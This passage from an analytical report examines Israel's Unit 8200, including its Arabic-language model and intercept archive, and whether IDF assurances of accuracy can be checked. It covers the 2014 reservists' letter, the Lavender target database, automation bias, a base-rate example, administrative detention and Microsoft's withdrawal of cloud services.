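Israel dealt much more openly with a case of purpose creep that affected its own population. In March 2020 the government wanted to trace the contacts of coronavirus carriers with a secret database of phone records that Shin Bet had built up over nearly two decades. Cahane recounts how the High Court required legislation for any lasting use of the database. The law the Knesset passed that July allowed the tracking for up to three weeks at a time, and only if there was no suitable alternative. People Shin Bet identified as contacts could appeal. The database held metadata, such as locations and who had called whom, but not the content of calls.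 No comparable ruling or statute is publicly known for training a model on Palestinian conversations, which are more revealing than metadata.

### The reservists' letter of 2014

Members of Unit 8200 objected to this difference in protection long before the unit built an LLM. On 12 September 2014, 43 veterans and reservists published an open letter to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the heads of the military and its intelligence branch, refusing to take part in further actions against Palestinians (Institute for Palestine Studies, *Open letter to Prime Minister Netanyahu*, 2014). They wrote that severe limits applied to surveillance of Israeli citizens, while Palestinians under military rule were "completely exposed". They said the unit made "no distinction" between people involved in violence and people who were not, and that the information it stored harmed innocent people.

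Waters, drawing on press coverage of the group, adds the allegation that soldiers had orders to collect details of adultery or sexual orientation that could be used to blackmail people into becoming informers. Soldiers of the lowest rank also allegedly often made the decision to wiretap a Palestinian, with no further approval.

The letter supports Campbell's premise that the unit collects the conversations of people it does not suspect, though it is not evidence about training a model. Its signatories had worked in the unit. They used pseudonyms and had an openly political aim, so their account needs some caution, but it matches what other insiders told reporters a decade later.

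The IDF responded mainly by attacking the signatories. Brigadier General Moti Almoz, then head of the IDF Spokesperson's Unit, accused them of exploiting their service to make a political point and promised serious disciplinary action, according to St. Louis Jewish Light's *IDF, fellow reservists condemn refusal letter* (2014). Waters reports that Almoz also denied the allegations of wrongdoing and dismissed the signatories as support staff. The denial went further than the IDF's March 2025 reply, which did not address privacy.

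The unit later removed signatories from reserve duty. The Forward's *Israel Unit Boots Veterans Who Refused To Spy on Palestinians*, citing Army Radio, reported that the unit's commander had barred all 43, but Ynet reported that the unit had dismissed only some. Both reports may be right if the commander barred all of them but only some were still being called up.

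## Accountability: whether the assurance of accuracy can be checked

Even if Unit 8200 had the legal right to use the intercepts, the people it monitors would still want to know whether the model's answers are true. The IDF's only response to that question was a general assurance that professionals ensure "maximum accuracy". This addresses the critics' concerns only if trained people review the tools' output, their review catches the errors, and those concerns are about accuracy.

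### Who reviews the output

Frenkel and Odenheimer's reporting in the New York Times provides some evidence of real review. They reported that the chatbot built on the IDF's Arabic model missed some slang and sometimes returned pipes instead of guns, but that officers who knew the dialects corrected it and the tool still sped up analysis. This was very likely the 8200 model, and if so, their report is the only published account of its errors. It partly supports the IDF, since the officers noticed the mistakes and had the skill to fix them.

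According to +972 Magazine, West Bank commanders can select suspects for arrest from translated intercepts without knowing Arabic. A commander who doesn't know Arabic can judge whether a translated sentence is alarming but can't check that the translation is accurate.

Critics have made a similar complaint about the unit itself. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) quotes the writer Ran Heilbrunn, who was trying to explain why the unit failed to foresee the attack of 7 October 2023. He argued that it had come to treat speech-to-text programs and Google Search as substitutes for fluent Arabic.

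The main dispute about the quality of review concerns Lavender, the database of suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. Sources told +972 Magazine that human approval of targets was a "rubber stamp" and that the army knew Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) reports one source as saying that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was male. At one point, Lavender had flagged up to 37,000 people. If the 10 per cent refers to the people it flagged, up to about 3,700 were misidentified.

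The IDF denies this account and points to its rules on analyst review. Both sides could be partly right, because officers under pressure may skip a check that the rules require. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, wrote in the institute's paper *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully judge the competing claims unless the IDF opens its systems. He leaned towards believing the sources because the IDF had struck so many targets that a thorough analysis of each seemed unlikely. His argument is weaker for officers reading transcripts in the West Bank, who may have more time.

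In April 2024 the IDF denied that it used AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Later that month the Guardian reported on footage of a February 2023 talk in which "Colonel Yoav" of Unit 8200 appeared to contradict the denial. He described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. The tool starts with people whom the IDF already links to an armed group, looks for features they share in surveillance data, and rates other people by how closely they match. Human Rights Watch, which analysed the talk, believes the tool is either Lavender or based on the same technology.

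A score for how likely someone is to belong to an armed group is a prediction, even if, as the IDF could argue, the tool only suggests names and an analyst does the identifying. The denial was therefore misleading at best, which is a reason not to take the later assurance about accuracy on trust.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Goshen of AI21 Labs warned against relying blindly on LLMs. He said they produce probable text and that "often, the answer makes no sense". Engineers call invented answers hallucinations. Campbell of Human Rights Watch called LLMs "guessing machines" whose errors are inherent. He added that the people who use these tools often didn't build them, and that research shows users tend to trust the tools more than the builders do.

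Nonsensical answers are easier to catch than plausible errors. An officer who asks for guns and gets pipes sees the mistake at once. If the model wrongly states that two men met in March, the sentence looks just like a correct one, and the officer can find the error only by going back to the recordings. Reviewing such answers works only if the tool shows its sources, as the IDF's Genie chatbot does, and if the officer opens them, which takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

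People often accept automated outputs without checking them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. Research on aviation and monitoring tasks found that users acted on a system's wrong advice and also overlooked problems that it failed to flag. Evidence from medical diagnosis with AI is similar. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable users are, so the IDF could reduce it through design and training.

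*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited. Its experiment compares respondents from the US Military Academy with the general public on a hypothetical target-identification task, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The paper also treats premature distrust as a danger, because people can also die when an officer ignores a correct warning.

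Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who now researches military and security studies at Oxford, told the reporters that an analyst with a tool like ChatGPT might "detect threats humans might miss". She also warned of "false connections and faulty conclusions". Analyst review can catch a false connection, because an officer sees it before acting. Review is much less useful for catching missed threats, because officers have little reason to look at calls the model did not flag.

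To find out how well its reviewers perform, the IDF would have to compare their decisions with what later turned out to be true. Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, argues that armed forces must keep reassessing a model after deployment, partly because its accuracy can decline over time. He sees no sign that the IDF learns from its strikes in this way. Arrests may be even harder to learn from. People in administrative detention get no trial to test the evidence against them, so a mistaken detention may never be recorded as a mistake. The IDF may therefore not know how accurate its tools are when it uses them to choose whom to detain.

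### A hypothetical search for rare threats

Even a good tool produces mostly false alarms when it searches a large population for something rare. Suppose Unit 8200 scans the conversations of one million people, of whom 1,000 are real threats. The tool detects 95 per cent of the threats and raises a false alarm for 2 per cent of everyone else. These figures are hypothetical and do not come from the IDF.

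| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |

The tool classifies 98 per cent of people correctly, so a spokesperson could honestly call it 98 per cent accurate. Yet more than 95 per cent of the 20,930 people it flags are harmless.

Analysts would then have to remove the harmless people from the list. If they cleared nine in ten of them and kept every real threat, the list would still contain 1,998 harmless people and 950 threats. Reviewing the full list at an hour per person would take about ten analysts a year. At 20 seconds per person, one analyst could finish in three weeks.

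The tool's flags are much more reliable if officers begin with people they already have good reason to suspect. Among 1,000 such people, including 100 real threats, the same tool would flag 95 correctly and 18 wrongly. It could therefore be fairly reliable for checking existing suspects but very unreliable for finding new ones. The sources expected the 8200 model to answer questions about specific individuals, which is closer to checking, but officers could also use it to search for new suspects.

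The unit already uses smaller models for searching, including one that looks for words that suggest "troublemaking". Anger at the occupation is not rare in the West Bank, so a tool that looks for it may raise few false alarms. The objection is that the army may arrest people for being angry.

### Arrests and administrative detention

Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the most pressing problem in the West Bank is the number of arrests the models make possible, not necessarily the models' accuracy. The lists of suspects keep growing as the army collects and processes more material. One source said that sometimes a division commander simply "wants 100 arrests per month".

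Administrative detention makes such numbers easier to reach. The army can hold a person for six months without charge or trial, on evidence it does not disclose, and can then renew the order. Several sources said a vague or general suspicion is often enough to detain someone.

Suppose a man tells his brother on the phone that he hates the soldiers at the checkpoint, and the software transcribes, translates and attributes the remark perfectly. The intelligence is accurate, but the man may be no danger to anyone. Whether his remark justifies six months in prison depends on how much suspicion the army requires, and better software cannot settle that. More accurate software could lead to more such detentions, because it would find more remarks like his.

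*Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published by +972 Magazine in August 2025, quotes an intelligence officer who had recently served in the West Bank. The officer said that when the army wants to arrest someone without a good enough reason, Unit 8200's archive of calls is "where they find the excuse". By this account, almost nobody in the territories is "clean" any more. The officer was talking about stored calls rather than the 8200 model, but a program that answers questions about a named person would make such a search much faster.

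Several sources in the same investigation insisted that the archive had "saved Israeli lives" by preventing attacks. Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200 from 2021 to 2024, had pushed for wider surveillance after a wave of stabbings in 2015. Many of the attackers were teenagers whom the security services had never heard of, and some may not have planned anything until the day of the attack. The best argument for searching everyone's calls is that methods that start from a known suspect are little use against such attackers. But they are rare and hard to tell apart from other angry teenagers, so a search for them would produce many false alarms, as in the hypothetical example.

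The IDF's published review rules concern only strike targets. They don't cover how strong a suspicion must be before soldiers detain someone, or whether anyone has to listen to the original call. The IDF may have internal rules on both points.

### Lawyers, courts and parliament

Military lawyers are the closest check on accuracy. An officer of the Military Advocate General's Corps traditionally advises on planned strikes, but Sylvia doubted that lawyers had rigorously examined every strike early in the war. He suggested that they may have only approved or rejected the predicted number of deaths. In arrest cases, a lawyer who reads the model's summary can judge whether the evidence would be sufficient if true, but not whether the summary is accurate.

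A military judge reviews administrative detention orders, and a detainee can petition Israel's Supreme Court. But neither the detainee nor his lawyer sees the secret evidence, so they cannot point out errors in it, such as a cousin's voice mistaken for the detainee's or a word that means something harmless in his village. The judge must rely largely on the security services' account. Berger, a former clerk at the Supreme Court, writes that courts in many democracies tend to defer to the government on national security, and that Israel's has faced the same limits.

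The Knesset's intelligence subcommittee, which meets in secret, could question the unit. No public evidence shows that it has asked about the model, but a secret hearing would not leave any. Berger is also sceptical of checks inside the security establishment. He argues that after the failure of October 2023, the unit has strong incentives to adopt more intrusive methods, and that few officials would want to second-guess a measure that might prevent another attack.

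### Microsoft's withdrawal of services

The only documented outside check on the unit's handling of Palestinian calls came from a supplier, and it concerned cloud storage and AI services, not the 8200 model.

On 6 August 2025 the three outlets behind the joint investigation reported that the unit stored an archive of Palestinian calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, though it was unclear how much belonged to the unit. Less than three months earlier, Microsoft (2025) had said it had found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken its terms of service. After the August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

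On 25 September, Microsoft's president announced the first results in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and had therefore disabled specified subscriptions. Smith did not name the military unit, but the Guardian identified it as Unit 8200.

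Microsoft and its lawyers examined only the company's own business records, not the ministry's files. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Covington's findings did not change after September, and the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* (2026) covered the completed review in June 2026 and the new controls Microsoft promised, such as stricter checks before it signs national security contracts. The Decoder pointed out that the review did not establish what the unit had stored or how officers used it. The review checked where the unit kept its data, and outsiders cannot use it to judge accuracy.

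The review let outsiders compare an IDF statement with someone else's records. After the August report appeared, the IDF Spokesperson told +972 Magazine that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. Seven weeks later, Microsoft reported that the defence ministry had been using its storage and AI services. The IDF may have meant that it rented the storage without Microsoft's active help, or it may have been distinguishing itself from the ministry that holds the contracts. Either way, the statement would have misled most people. This is probably the best reason in the public record for having someone outside the IDF check its assurance of accuracy.

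The IDF made no official comment when Microsoft cut off the services. Fabian reported in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services* that, according to military officials, Unit 8200 had backed up its data in advance and lost nothing. An unnamed security official told the Associated Press that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the IDF, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post the same thing.

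Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* argued instead that the move was liable to harm national security because the stored calls help the IDF detect planned attacks. The officials had an interest in playing down the loss, but if they were right, Microsoft's decision did little to limit the surveillance. Sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from shifting the work to its other Azure subscriptions.

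Suppliers probably have even less control over a model that the unit built itself and runs on an internal system. Microsoft acknowledged in May 2025 that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. OpenAI reportedly refused to provide offline access, but this did not stop the unit's project. Berger warns that if companies cut off services more often, security agencies may stop relying on them. He also doubts that companies are well placed to decide which surveillance programmes are legitimate.

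An examiner with a security clearance could test the model without revealing anything to an adversary. The examiner would take a sample of its answers, listen to the recordings behind them and count the mistakes, including those the analysts had missed. There is no public evidence that anyone outside the IDF has done this.
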